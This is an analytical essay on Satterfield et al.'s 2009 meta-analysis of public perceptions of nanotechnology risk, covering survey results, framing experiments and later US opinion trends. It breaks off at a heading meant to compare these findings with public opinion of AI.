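# Satterfield et al.'s 2009 meta-analysis of nanotechnology risk perception as a guide to AI

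## Why researchers expected the public to fear nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In September 2009 *Nature Nanotechnology* published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies, of how the public perceived the technology's risks. Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be, which can differ from the danger experts calculate. Terre Satterfield led the work with Milind Kandlikar and Christian Beaudrie, her colleagues at the University of British Columbia, and with Barbara Herr Harthorn and Joseph Conti, the director and a former fellow of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to the university's press release, *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009).

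Satterfield et al. pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. Earlier technologies had given them reason to expect a fearful public, but they did not find one. The surveys recorded opinion unusually early, before most people had any experience of nanotechnology, which is the main reason to compare their paper with surveys about artificial intelligence (AI).

### What nanotechnology promised and what might go wrong

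Materials can behave differently at very small sizes for two reasons, according to *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a July 2004 report by the UK's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. A given mass of material has more surface area when it comes in smaller pieces, so it can react more readily. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects also begin to change its optical, electrical and magnetic behaviour. The academies preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because a computer chip, a sunscreen and a drug carrier may have little in common except tiny dimensions. This variety is awkward for pollsters, who usually asked people for a single opinion of nanotechnology as a whole.

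In January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative worth about $500 million (*Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, 2000). He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumour of only a few cells. He said some of this would take 20 years or more. The plan meant an 84 percent rise in federal spending on the field, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution*. By 2011, the United States had put more than $14 billion into the initiative, according to *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011).

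The properties that made the particles useful also worried toxicologists. The British academies thought that at least some manufactured nanoparticles would be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical, and that they would probably enter cells more easily. Carbon nanotubes (tiny rolls of carbon) looked enough like asbestos fibres that the academies wanted to restrict workers' exposure until there were more studies. But the academies thought many nanotechnologies posed no new health risk, and nearly all the concern was about particles that are free to move rather than fixed inside a product.

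There was little hard evidence that nanotechnology was either harmful or safe. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre on environmental nanotechnology at Rice University, told the Science Committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2003 that some sunscreens put nanoscale ceramics on people's skin, and that no one knew whether this was a cause for concern. Six years later, a month before the meta-analysis came out, Reuters reported that seven women had suffered lung damage while working in a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. Two of them died, and Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech* described these as the first deaths linked to nanotechnology. The women had worked for months without proper protection, so it is hard to say how much of the harm the particles caused.

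Much of the early publicity went to a far more speculative danger, the "grey goo" scenario, in which machines that build copies of themselves atom by atom escape control and consume everything on the planet. In Michael Crichton's best-selling novel *Prey*, swarms of nanorobots hunt living creatures. The British academies saw no evidence that anyone would build such self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Colvin also called grey goo fiction, but she feared it might weaken public support for nanotechnology.

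### The precedents of nuclear power and genetically modified food

Nuclear power and, more recently, genetically modified (GM) food had shown that the public could turn against a new technology. In the 1960s, promoters of nuclear power presented it as clean and safe. The public turned against it while experts still vouched for its safety, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 then strengthened the opposition. Colvin told Congress that the GM industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt", losing billions in revenue, although its critics had no sound data showing a threat.

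People drew different lessons from the GM case. Colvin blamed a shortage of public data, saying companies had not produced and shared enough research, good or bad, to answer their critics. Julia Moore was a senior adviser at the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, and was writing a book on the dispute. In *New Technologies*, Moore (2003) pointed out that 15 years of research supported by European governments, costing over $60 million, had found no greater health risk from GM crops, but Europeans did not believe it. Americans also had doubts about the food. In a 2001 poll, 52 percent thought it unsafe and 93 percent wanted labels, but they kept eating it because, in Moore's view, they trusted the Food and Drug Administration. Britons had lost that kind of trust during the "mad cow" crisis of 1996.

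If Colvin was right, early safety research and open discussion would protect nanotechnology. She cited the Human Genome Project, which had set aside a few percent of its budget for ethical and social questions and met little opposition. That is a single case, and the project might have met little opposition without that spending. If Moore was right, good data would help only where people already trusted whoever presented it.

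The historians McCray and Eardley-Pryor argue in *Take a Little Risk* that promoters and opponents of nanotechnology both invoked past controversies (GM organisms, nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and asbestos) to shape opinion and policy. There was little direct evidence of public alarm. Moore conceded in 2003 that there was no popular revolt. The only public polls she knew of had found that over half of Europeans and about a third of Americans could not say whether nanotechnology would make the future better or worse.

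Industry shared this worry, and it lasted. *How Nanotech Risk Perception Informs EHS Decision Making* (Harthorn, 2010) reported early results from a survey of companies that handled nanomaterials. Of 58 firms, 66 percent agreed that they worried about an "unwarranted public backlash" like the one over GM food in Europe. Most of the firms were American, and fewer than one in five of those contacted took part, so the figure may not hold for the whole industry.

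Politicians hoped to act early this time. Michael Honda, a California congressman on the House science committee, argued that nanotechnology was new enough that they could deal with unintended consequences before they occurred, which had not happened with GM food. Lawmakers wrote this aim into U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law that December. It called for research on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, and for regular public discussions through citizens' panels and other means. The concerns it named included the use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity".

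The National Science Foundation has funded the Santa Barbara centre since 2006, partly to track perceptions of risk as they formed. The case for such work was partly economic. David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told a Senate subcommittee in 2008 that consumers might one day look for a "No-Nano" label if government and industry failed to build public confidence. Harthorn told the Santa Barbara Independent in 2009 that the surveys could help anticipate how people would respond, but she would not call them predictive.

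By then about 1,000 consumer products used nanotechnology in some way, including odour-resistant socks and tanning lotions. Pidgeon and colleagues still thought nanotechnology was probably unique in that researchers had studied perceptions of it before any major commercial deployment.

### How people judge risks

Engineers calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Lay people also consider other factors, which researchers had spent four decades identifying. Some researchers studied psychometric variables, the qualities of a hazard that predict how risky people judge it to be. One such variable is whether people choose the hazard. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they take them voluntarily, as in driving, than when others impose them, as with a nuclear plant. The psychologist Paul Slovic and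 his colleagues later found a much smaller gap.

Moore saw the same quality in the GM dispute. Almost three-quarters of processed foods contained unlabelled ingredients from GM crops, so shoppers had no chance to refuse them. She contrasted this with a clothing catalogue that openly sold stain-resistant "Nano-Care" trousers as a premium product.

According to Harthorn's list, a new technology is also harder to accept if it is unfamiliar, man-made, invisible, irreversible or poorly understood by science, if it endangers children, or if it might cause a dreaded outcome such as cancer. Free nanoparticles seem to have several of these qualities, so anyone relying on the list alone would have expected the public to fear nanotechnology.

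Affect is the quick good or bad feeling that something evokes and that colours judgements of its risk. A study of product labels by Michael Siegrist and Carmen Keller suggests how it works. As Pidgeon and colleagues summarise it, a label saying that a product contained nanotechnology made people see more risk and less benefit in it. A bad feeling about the product would produce both changes, while a cool calculation would not obviously do so, since a product can be both hazardous and useful. However, the study was exploratory, and some people may have reasoned that nobody would label something harmless.

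Trust matters because most people cannot check for themselves whether a particle is safe and must decide whether to believe the regulator, the company or the campaign group. The public standing of the Food and Drug Administration in the GM dispute is one example, and events in Britain after 1996 show how quickly such standing can be lost. As Satterfield said in *Public attitudes to nanotechnology*, "It's much easier to destroy trust than gain it". In a 2008 US survey, Harthorn and her colleagues asked about events that might raise or lower trust. News that a nanotechnology product had made people sick and was still on sale would lower it, while independent watchdogs looking into complaints would raise it.

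All of this is evidence against the knowledge deficit model, the view that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. The model appealed to scientists who faced protests over nuclear power because it implied that explaining the real risks would reduce the fear. Many studies since have found that information alone does not change perceptions much, and it can even backfire. Moore cited research in which people found genetic engineering "yuckier" the more they learned about how it moves genes between organisms. Teaching people toxicology also does not address the objection that a company profits while others bear the risk.

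Still, the model was plausible for nanotechnology. In the survey that the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering commissioned, only 29 percent of Britons had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer any definition. Of those who could, 68 percent expected it to improve life and 4 percent expected it to make life worse. Results like these led some researchers to expect that support would grow as more people learned of the technology, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

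### The four hypotheses

Satterfield and her colleagues drew four hypotheses from this history, each backed by some evidence from earlier technologies, and tested whether the surveys supported them for nanotechnology.

Researchers' first expectation was that people's aversion to nanotechnology's risks would outweigh their appreciation of its benefits. Surveys would count against this if people who saw more benefit regularly outnumbered those who saw more risk. But such surveys would not settle the matter if many respondents had no view, because the undecided could still come to fear nanotechnology.

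Contrary to the knowledge deficit model, the next hypothesis is that more knowledge does not reduce aversion. Finding that better-informed people are less averse would count against it, but surveys are a rather weak test. Most measure familiarity, meaning how much respondents say they have heard or know, rather than tested knowledge. They also question each person only once. People who already like new technology may read more about it, so familiarity and approval could go together even if reading changed nobody's mind.

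The authors also expected judgements to be malleable, meaning that people would change them when given information about risks. It would count against this hypothesis if respondents read about possible harms and gave much the same ratings as before. Only an experiment can test this directly. A high unsure share, the percentage of respondents who say they do not know whether benefits or risks are greater, is indirect evidence at best, because someone with no opinion may be easy to persuade or may remain indifferent.

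The fourth hypothesis is that the known predictors of perceived risk, including psychometric variables, trust and affect, also hold for nanotechnology. It would be weakened if people who distrusted regulators, or who saw exposure as involuntary, rated the risks no higher than others did. This hypothesis is the least precise of the four, because it covers so many predictors that some are likely to hold and others to fail. Unfamiliarity is one of the qualities expected to make a technology seem risky, so if people who had never heard of nanotechnology were not especially worried by it, that would be evidence against both this hypothesis and the expectation of fear.

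## What 22 pooled surveys showed

Satterfield et al. combined the answers from the 22 surveys in which other pollsters had asked much the same questions. The surveys covered 23 countries, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, names some of them: annual telephone polls of about 1,000 Americans for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, telephone polls in Canada and Japan, and the face-to-face survey of Britons that the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering commissioned.

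### What the surveys had in common

According to Pidgeon and colleagues, only 11 of the 22 surveys included a comparable question about familiarity, and only nine asked people to weigh benefits against risks. The study's best-known figures therefore each come from half the surveys or fewer, and the familiarity and benefit figures do not come from the same set of respondents.

Accounts differ on the years the surveys covered, but 2002 to 2009 is the most reliable range. Pidgeon and colleagues give those dates, as does a slide by Beaudrie that Harthorn showed to Californian officials in *Engineered nanomaterials in societal context* (2018). Beaudrie and Harthorn both worked on the meta-analysis. *Pacific Standard* reported that the surveys dated from 2004 onwards, and Besley describes a synthesis of work up to 2008.

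None of these accounts explains how the team chose the surveys. The choice could have mattered. Besley searched a database of journal articles, kept only studies that had tried to get a representative sample, and ended up with a partly different list.

The accounts also do not give the weight each survey received. Pidgeon and colleagues describe the familiarity figure as a share of all the participants who answered the question, which suggests that large surveys counted for more than small ones. Weighting by size can change a result considerably. If 25 percent of people in a survey of 500 and 71 percent in a survey of 2,000 had heard nothing about nanotechnology, the simple average would be 48 percent, but the share of all 2,500 people would be about 62 percent.

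### The main figures

Just over 51 percent of participants said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology, with individual surveys ranging from 25 to 71 percent. The 71 percent probably comes from the British survey, in which 29 percent had heard of the technology.

That range is far too wide to be due to chance. Some of it must reflect real differences between countries and years, and some probably comes from how pollsters worded their questions and reached people. The figure changed sharply even within one series of polls in one country. Besley reports that 42 percent of Americans had heard nothing of nanotechnology in 2006 and 2007, 49 percent in 2008 and 37 percent in 2009. In samples of about 1,000, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than four or five points. The pooled 51 percent is a rough average of very different results, so it is not a reliable measure of awareness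 in any particular country.

In the nine surveys that compared benefits with risks, people who saw more benefit outnumbered those who saw more risk by 3 to 1, and an average of 44 percent were unsure. Pidgeon and colleagues add that a majority saw more benefit in seven of the nine. They probably mean a majority of those who took a side, because with 44 percent unsure and a 3 to 1 split among the rest, those who saw more benefit would be about 42 percent of all respondents.

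The nine surveys may not have offered the same answers, either. In the American polls, respondents could say that benefits would outweigh risks, that risks would outweigh benefits, that the two would be about equal, or that they were not sure. People who chose "about equal" had a view, but a 3 to 1 ratio leaves them out. In a 2004 European survey that Besley also describes, 29 percent thought nanotechnology would improve their way of life, 6 percent thought it would make things worse, 12 percent expected no effect, and 53 percent did not know enough to answer. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by nearly 5 to 1 but made up less than a third of the sample.

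Other research teams asked a series of questions about particular risks, then a series about particular benefits, and compared the scores instead of asking for an overall verdict. Besley found that these methods also produced more positive than negative views, so the direction of the result does not seem to depend on the question format, though the size of the lead might.

### More benefit than risk

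The expectation that aversion to risk would outweigh appreciation of benefits was wrong by a wide margin in most of the surveys that could test it. Researchers had expected the respondents to be wary of anything so unfamiliar.

The large unsure share still left room for a reversal. In an illustration that ignores "about equal" answers, 44 of 100 respondents are unsure and the other 56 split 3 to 1, with 42 for benefits and 14 for risks. If all the unsure then made up their minds, 36 of the 44, or about 82 percent, would have to side with risk to bring the two camps level. Even if they split 3 to 1 against nanotechnology, the benefit camp would still lead by 53 to 47.

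The required share of unsure respondents is somewhat smaller if there is a middle group. If 16 of the 100 had said "about equal" and kept that view, the camps would start at 30 and 10, and 32 of the 44 unsure respondents, or 73 percent, would have to side with risk.

The benefit camp could also lose its lead without any of the unsure taking a side. In the original illustration, if 14 of the 42 people in that camp switched to the risk camp, each camp would have 28. Each switch narrows the gap by two, while an unsure person who sides with risk narrows it by only one. Satterfield et al. drew attention to the 44 percent who were unsure, but how firmly the other 56 percent hold their views matters at least as much.

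### Familiarity and approval

In the pooled surveys, people who were more familiar with nanotechnology tended to view it more favourably, and people who were unfamiliar with it were not strongly averse to it. Satterfield et al. had instead expected, based on earlier technologies, that greater knowledge would not reduce aversion to risk. Besley describes the link between familiarity and favourable views as real but marginal. Satterfield et al. limited the finding to an "early and controversy-free period".

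Pacific Standard quotes Satterfield et al. as writing that familiarity with nanotechnology "does correspond to positive evaluations" of its applications. This correlation could arise because telling people about nanotechnology makes them like it, but at least two other explanations also fit.

Approval may come before familiarity, since people who already like technology may read more about it. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values shape beliefs about risk, found that a cultural outlook favourable to technology strongly predicted who was familiar with nanotechnology among 1,850 people. The group concluded that commentators who expected familiarity to reduce perceived risk were confusing cause and effect. A research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) describes this outlook as individualistic and hierarchical. Familiar respondents were much more likely to hold these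 values, which roughly means they preferred free markets to regulation and were comfortable with differences in rank and authority.

The link could also come from some third factor that raises both familiarity and approval, such as education. In the studies Besley reviewed, men and people with more schooling or higher incomes were sometimes more positive about nanotechnology.

The link often remains after researchers adjust for some of these factors. In German and French surveys outside the meta-analysis, awareness was still associated with approval after adjustments for demographic and several other differences. The Australian study *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (2015) found that moderately familiar people saw less risk than slightly familiar people, who saw less than people with no familiarity, even after adjustment for age and gender. But neither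 age nor gender measures a person's values, so this pattern is compatible with the Cultural Cognition Project's explanation.

Another limitation is that most of these surveys measured only self-reported familiarity. In studies that used true-or-false questions, Besley found that general scientific literacy predicted support better than knowledge of nanotechnology did. But those studies measured support for policies such as research funding, so they are hard to compare with the rest. Overall, the meta-analysis gives good evidence that ignorance of nanotechnology did not produce fear of it, but much weaker evidence that learning about it produced approval.

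### Trust, affect and culture

The hypothesis about predictors of perceived risk had a mixed result. Satterfield et al. found that psychometric variables, trust and affect drove perceptions of nanotechnology risk, as they had for earlier technologies, with the clear exception of unfamiliarity, a standard psychometric variable.

Satterfield et al. also found that demographic and cultural variables mediated the influence of trust and affect, and could reverse it. People who trust the authorities, or who have a good feeling about a technology, normally see less risk in it, but in some groups the relationship ran the other way. As a hypothetical example, people who trust their regulator may take an official warning more seriously than people who don't, and so see more risk. The published accounts do not identify the groups where this happened, so the finding is hard to apply to a new case.

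One study in Besley's review shows how a cultural variable can interfere with another predictor, though in that case the predictor was knowledge. Dominique Brossard and colleagues found that religious Americans were less supportive of funding nanotechnology, and that support stayed low even among those who were relatively knowledgeable. A German survey found little sign that religion mattered, so a forecast based on the American result would have been wrong in Germany.

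It also matters whom people trust. In a small mail survey about nanotechnology in food, Michael Siegrist's group found that people who trusted scientists and regulators saw more benefit in such food, as did people who trusted the food industry. Only trust in the industry also went with seeing less risk, a difference that a single question about trust would have obscured.

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to anticipate opinion. The familiar predictors were still the right things to measure, but a researcher could not assume in advance how strongly trust or affect would influence opinion, or, in some cases, in which direction.

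### From unsure to malleable

Satterfield et al. took the 44 percent as a sign that risk judgements were "highly malleable". This was the study's most influential claim and the one with the least direct evidence.

Unsure respondents may be open to persuasion or indifferent, but some may think there is too little evidence to justify a view, and they might be quite hard to persuade. The university's press release, *Public attitudes to nanotechnology*, supports this last reading in places. It says the authors were reassured that people had not judged hastily, and it quotes Satterfield as saying, "You don't normally get that reluctance". The pooled figure does not distinguish between these groups, and the size of the unsure share probably also depends on whether the interviewer offered "not sure" as an answer.

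Some of the people who did give an answer probably knew little about nanotechnology. About half of respondents had heard nothing of it, but well over half had an opinion. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, so the overlap is uncertain. However, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues also observed in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people who know little about the technology readily form views on it.

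Pidgeon and colleagues call such answers "constructed", meaning that respondents form an opinion during the interview, partly from cues in the questions, rather than retrieving one they already held. The article cites Fischhoff and Fischhoff's warning about biotechnology surveys that respondents end up guessing what the questions mean and investigators end up guessing what the answers mean. Pidgeon and colleagues even wonder whether taking part in a survey could lead people to see nanotechnology as a risk when they had not before.

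If the wording of a questionnaire produces an opinion, different wording could presumably produce a different one. In that case, many more people than the 44 percent have malleable opinions, and the 3 to 1 lead is less solid than the arithmetic above implies.

But respondents also construct answers from attitudes they already hold, and those may be firm. In discussion groups in the United States and Britain, people seemed to judge nanotechnology by a general belief that new technology benefits society. Interviews in South Carolina by Susanna Priest and colleagues suggested the same. Someone who has admired science for 40 years may form an opinion of nanotechnology in ten seconds and still be slow to give it up. This explanation fits Besley's finding that a person's general attitude to science is among the most consistent predictors of views on nanotechnology.

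There is some evidence that the favourable view could hold after people reflect on it. Most participants in an early American project by Jane Macoubrie felt that benefits outweighed risks after several hours of deliberation. In other projects, people remained ambivalent no matter how much they learned, and many doubted that government and industry would act in the public's interest.

Satterfield and her colleagues did not always put the claim so strongly. Their abstract first uses "highly malleable" and later "the potential malleability of perceptions", and the 2011 article by Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield uses "potentially labile", meaning liable to change. The weaker wording is easier to defend. The surveys showed that many people had not settled on a view, so perceptions could change, but they did not show how much information or what sort of event would change them.

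"Judgments could go either way," Satterfield said in the paper's press release. Harthorn told the Santa Barbara Independent that the share of respondents who were unsure mattered more than the favourable majority, because it meant that judgements were "still in the making". She attributed the indecision to sparse media coverage and to campaign groups that had not kept the public informed.

Harthorn would not call the research predictive, but in the same interview she called public perceptions "pretty predictive" of how people behave. These remarks are compatible because people's current opinions of a technology may be a fair guide to how they treat it now, but a 2009 survey can't be used to predict what they will think after an accident or a scandal. Satterfield et al. concluded that researchers would have to develop new methods for understanding future responses, and Kahan (2009) also saw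 a need for more research in *The evolution of risk perceptions*, a commentary in the same journal. The obvious next step was to give people information about risks and measure whether their answers changed.

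## Experiments and later surveys on whether opinion could shift

Several teams ran experiments on whether opinion about nanotechnology could shift, some of them before the meta-analysis came out. Most gave similar groups of people different information and compared their answers.

### Ten descriptions of nanotechnology

Michael Cobb of North Carolina State University built an early experiment into a 2004 telephone survey. The survey reached 1,536 American adults, according to NISE Net, an American science education network. Each respondent heard one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology, some of which covered only its health benefits or only its health risks. Besley reports that one-sided descriptions changed how people saw the balance of risks and benefits. In *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (2005), Cobb described the effects as consistent but not especially large.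 Specific risks and benefits also influenced people more than general statements about the merits of science.

A 2006 poll for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies questioned the same people before and after they heard a few paragraphs of basic information. Men, Republicans and people educated beyond high school were more likely to switch from no opinion to seeing more benefit than risk. This seemed to support the familiarity hypothesis, at least for some groups. But Kahan, Braman and colleagues pointed out in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) that people who answer the same question twice may change their answer to seem open-minded, so their own experiment asked each person only once.

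### Balanced information and cultural values

Kahan's team questioned about 1,850 Americans online in December 2006 and published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. Everyone read a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 350 people also read two paragraphs, one on benefits such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, the other on risks such as harm from inhaled particles and loss of privacy to invisible devices. All participants then judged whether the benefits or the risks would be greater.

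The team also measured people's values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian, meaning more concerned with the group than with personal freedom. Cultural cognition is the tendency to judge risks in line with such values. An individualist who admires business has a motive to doubt that its products are dangerous, because the danger would justify restrictions, while an egalitarian who blames business for inequality has a motive to believe they are dangerous.

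Under the familiarity hypothesis, the two paragraphs should have raised support, especially among people who knew little about nanotechnology. Polls had made this plausible. In one, 59 percent of people who were aware of nanotechnology supported it, compared with 28 percent of those who were not (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*). Similarly, among the 1,500 people who read only the definition, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology saw more benefit than risk, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

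Yet the information made almost no difference overall. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that people who saw more benefit led by 53 percent to 36 without the information and by 57 to 38 with it, which was not a significant change. People who had previously heard little or nothing about nanotechnology averaged 2.51 without the information and 2.50 with it, on a four-point scale where higher scores mean more benefit.

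Opinion moved in opposite directions, which the average did not show. The best-known figures are in Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, which compares hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians. Without information, 61 percent of each group saw more benefit than risk. With information, the share was 86 percent among hierarchical individualists and 23 percent among egalitarian communitarians.

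Those percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the groups' average scores differed much less with and without information. Hierarchical individualists scored 2.65 without it and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians scored 2.73 and 2.57. The informed group was also small, with perhaps 90 people of each cultural type if the four types were about equally common. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people with different values drew different conclusions from the same text, but how far apart the information pushed them is less certain.

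Kahan and colleagues also argued against the familiarity hypothesis on the grounds that people familiar with nanotechnology saw less risk in nuclear power, mad cow disease, GM food and private gun ownership too. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have made them less worried about guns. This fits the group's view that people's values explain both their familiarity with nanotechnology and their approval of it. If so, their approval is a poor guide to what others will think once they know more.

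The familiarity hypothesis could survive in a weaker form, because reading two paragraphs in a ten-minute questionnaire is not much like living with a technology for years. *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) reports that the share of people in Australia who had never heard of nanotechnology fell from 49 percent in 2005 to 34 percent in 2008, while the share who felt concerned or alarmed about it fell from 14 to 9 percent. Greater awareness may have helped reduce concern, or favourable publicity may have caused both changes.

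Later experiments by the same group suggested that opinion was easy to influence but hard to move in a chosen direction. In one, about 1,600 Americans read arguments from fictional experts and tended to agree with whichever expert seemed to share their values, regardless of that expert's position. When people saw experts with values like their own on both sides, the cultural groups' opinions moved closer together.

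Another experiment varied which uses of nanotechnology the text emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists see more benefit but made egalitarians and communitarians see more risk, and emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. When the text stressed that nanotechnology could remove arsenic from groundwater or protect against biological weapons, people saw more risk in nanotechnology overall. Kahan and Rejeski thought that anxiety about arsenic and weapons had carried over to nanotechnology. *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* reports that Satterfield et al. likewise warned that bungled attempts to educate the public could turn people against the technology.

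### The order of risks and benefits

In a 2012 follow-up to the meta-analysis, Satterfield, Conti and colleagues reported a telephone survey of 1,100 US residents. Some heard about benefits before risks, and others heard about risks first. The order significantly changed how acceptable they found the technology. It also changed their trust in regulation, in ways that depended on whether they already felt good or bad about nanotechnology.

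Neither group learned more than the other, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the result. A person with a settled view should give much the same answer in either order. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many respondents were forming their opinions during the interview.

The answer options also seem to affect survey results. When Kahan's team asked Americans how nanotechnology made them feel, 78 percent chose "neither good nor bad". A German survey in 2007 asked the same question without a neutral option, and 77 percent said they felt good or very good. Opinion in the two countries may have differed, but probably not by that much.

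The share of people who are unsure also varies with the method. It averaged 44 percent in the pooled surveys. In Kahan's experiment, only 11 percent of those who read just a definition of nanotechnology gave no opinion, although 81 percent of them had heard little or nothing about it before. Kahan's respondents had to skip the question if they were unsure. Many people who said they were unsure in the pooled surveys might have picked a side if they, too, had just read a definition and had to skip the question to give no opinion.

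All these experiments measured opinion within minutes of giving people information. Someone who hears about risks last may rate nanotechnology lower at the end of a call and have forgotten the subject a week later. To detect a lasting change, researchers would have to question the same people again after weeks or months. But the effects could also be stronger outside an interview, where people hear the same message repeatedly and choose sources they already agree with. For that reason, Kahan and colleagues thought cultural groups might divide even more sharply in real life.

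At least one American study surveyed the same people again and found that their views had begun to diverge from those of experts, especially on risks to society rather than to health or the environment (*Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?*). This suggests that opinions really changed, but a panel study without a comparison group cannot show what caused the change.

### American opinion from 2006 to 2016

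Kahan said that American opinion was "up for grabs" and could divide as it had over nuclear power and global warming unless there was a major effort to educate and engage the public (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *U.S. Attitudes Could Divide Like Those on Nuclear Power and Global Warming*). The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, offers a partial check because it asked Americans the same question about nanotechnology in four different years. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018) reports the results. The ratios in the last row are calculated from the rounded percentages.

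| | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 40% | 39% | 37% | 50% |
| About equal | 19% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Harms greater | 9% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Don't know | 32% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
| Number of people | 1,864 | 2,021 | 963 | 911 |
| Ratio of benefits to harms | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Between 2006 and 2010, Americans became less certain. The share who answered "don't know" rose by 11 points, while the share who thought benefits and harms were about equal fell by 10. The share who saw more benefit hardly changed.

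By 2016 the unsure share had halved. The benefit share had risen 13 points and the harm share 7, so the lead for benefits grew from 26 points to 32. The ratio of benefit to harm still fell, because the harm share had started much smaller and grew proportionally faster.

Each survey questioned a different sample, so the figures cannot show who changed their mind. If only people who had been unsure moved, about a third of them sided with harm. About 80 percent of all the unsure would have had to side with harm for the two camps to be equal after 2010. The undecided people who had worried researchers seem to have split in favour of nanotechnology, though by a smaller margin than people who already had a view.

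Education made a large difference. In 2016, 65 percent of people with a graduate degree saw more benefit than harm and 7 percent saw more harm, compared with 33 and 27 percent of people without a high school diploma. In both groups, 22 percent were unsure. In 2010, only 9 percent of people without a diploma saw more harm, and 56 percent were unsure. Each group had only 100 to 120 people, so the figures could easily be off by several points, but the gap between the groups is far larger than that.

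The survey results show that opinion had not turned against nanotechnology by 2016. They are not broken down by cultural values, so they cannot confirm or refute Kahan's forecast that Americans would divide along those lines.

### Why no backlash came

Researchers who study the social amplification of risk ask why public concern about some hazards grows far beyond experts' estimates of the risk. This usually takes a combination of things, such as an alarming event, heavy media coverage, a failure by a company or regulator, and someone to blame. An attenuated hazard is the opposite, a possible danger that gets little public attention or concern. Pidgeon and colleagues thought in 2011 that nanotechnology might be one.

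Media coverage of nanotechnology was sparse and mostly favourable. Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf tracked American and British news from 2000 to 2009 and found very few articles about health or environmental risks, and many more about benefits. When articles mentioned risks, the warnings usually came from scientists rather than campaign groups. Groups such as Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund tried to stay involved in the debate. Pidgeon and colleagues contrast this sharply with the dispute over biotechnology.

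Nanotechnology also had no accident big enough to keep it in the news. Friedman and Egolf had found none by the time of their study, and the 2009 deaths at the Chinese paint factory evidently did not have that effect. By contrast, the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 drew extensive coverage around the world.

People knew little about nanotechnology, so they relied on their general view that new technology is useful. In the 2007 German survey, people mostly associated "nanotechnology" with miniature devices and self-cleaning surfaces, and hardly anyone mentioned a frightening image. Simons and colleagues concluded that favourable attitudes rested on hope and fascination rather than knowledge, and might change suddenly if the news linked nanotechnology to actual harm.

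This goodwill did not extend to every use. In several surveys, most people wanted their food free of nanotechnology. When Siegrist's team described food that nanotechnology had made healthier, people found it less attractive than unmodified food. A backlash could therefore have begun with one kind of product while most people liked nanotechnology in general.

The dispute over sunscreen in Australia came closest to a shift in opinion. The campaign group Friends of the Earth published a list of sunscreens without nanoparticles, and in May 2011 the Australian Education Union said it would advise teachers to use only such products. At least one manufacturer advertised its sunscreen as "not nano". The country's medicines regulator found insufficient evidence that the particles could get through the outer layers of skin. Consumer Affairs Victoria warned in its *Consumer outlook* that the word "nano"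 was beginning to alarm consumers and that teachers might end up choosing less effective sunscreen. The campaign changed a large organisation's advice without any accident having occurred, but this is not evidence that Australians in general changed their minds.

### Whether events ever tested opinion

Satterfield et al. said only that judgements could change, so the lack of a backlash does not refute their claim that opinion was malleable. A serious accident that left opinion unchanged would have been strong evidence against the claim, but no such accident happened. The experiments support a modest version of it, which is that wording, order and emphasis can change what people say in an interview.

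People can defend the claim that opinion could shift by saying it was never tested, but if they count an event as a real shock only when it changes opinion, no evidence could ever show that opinion is firm. American opinion barely moved between the 2008 and 2010 surveys despite the paint factory deaths, though this was a weak test because most Americans had probably never heard of the deaths. In a fairer test, researchers would decide beforehand how much news coverage counts as a shock, then question the same people before and after it.

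The surveys count more heavily against the stronger fear that the public would reject nanotechnology as it had GM food. Between 2010 and 2016, many Americans seem to have formed an opinion without any major scandal or campaign, and most of them thought the benefits outweighed the risks, so uncertainty alone did not lead to opposition. An accident might still have changed that, and Friedman and Egolf suspected that years of sparse news coverage could make the public more distrustful if one happened.

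## How public opinion of AI compares

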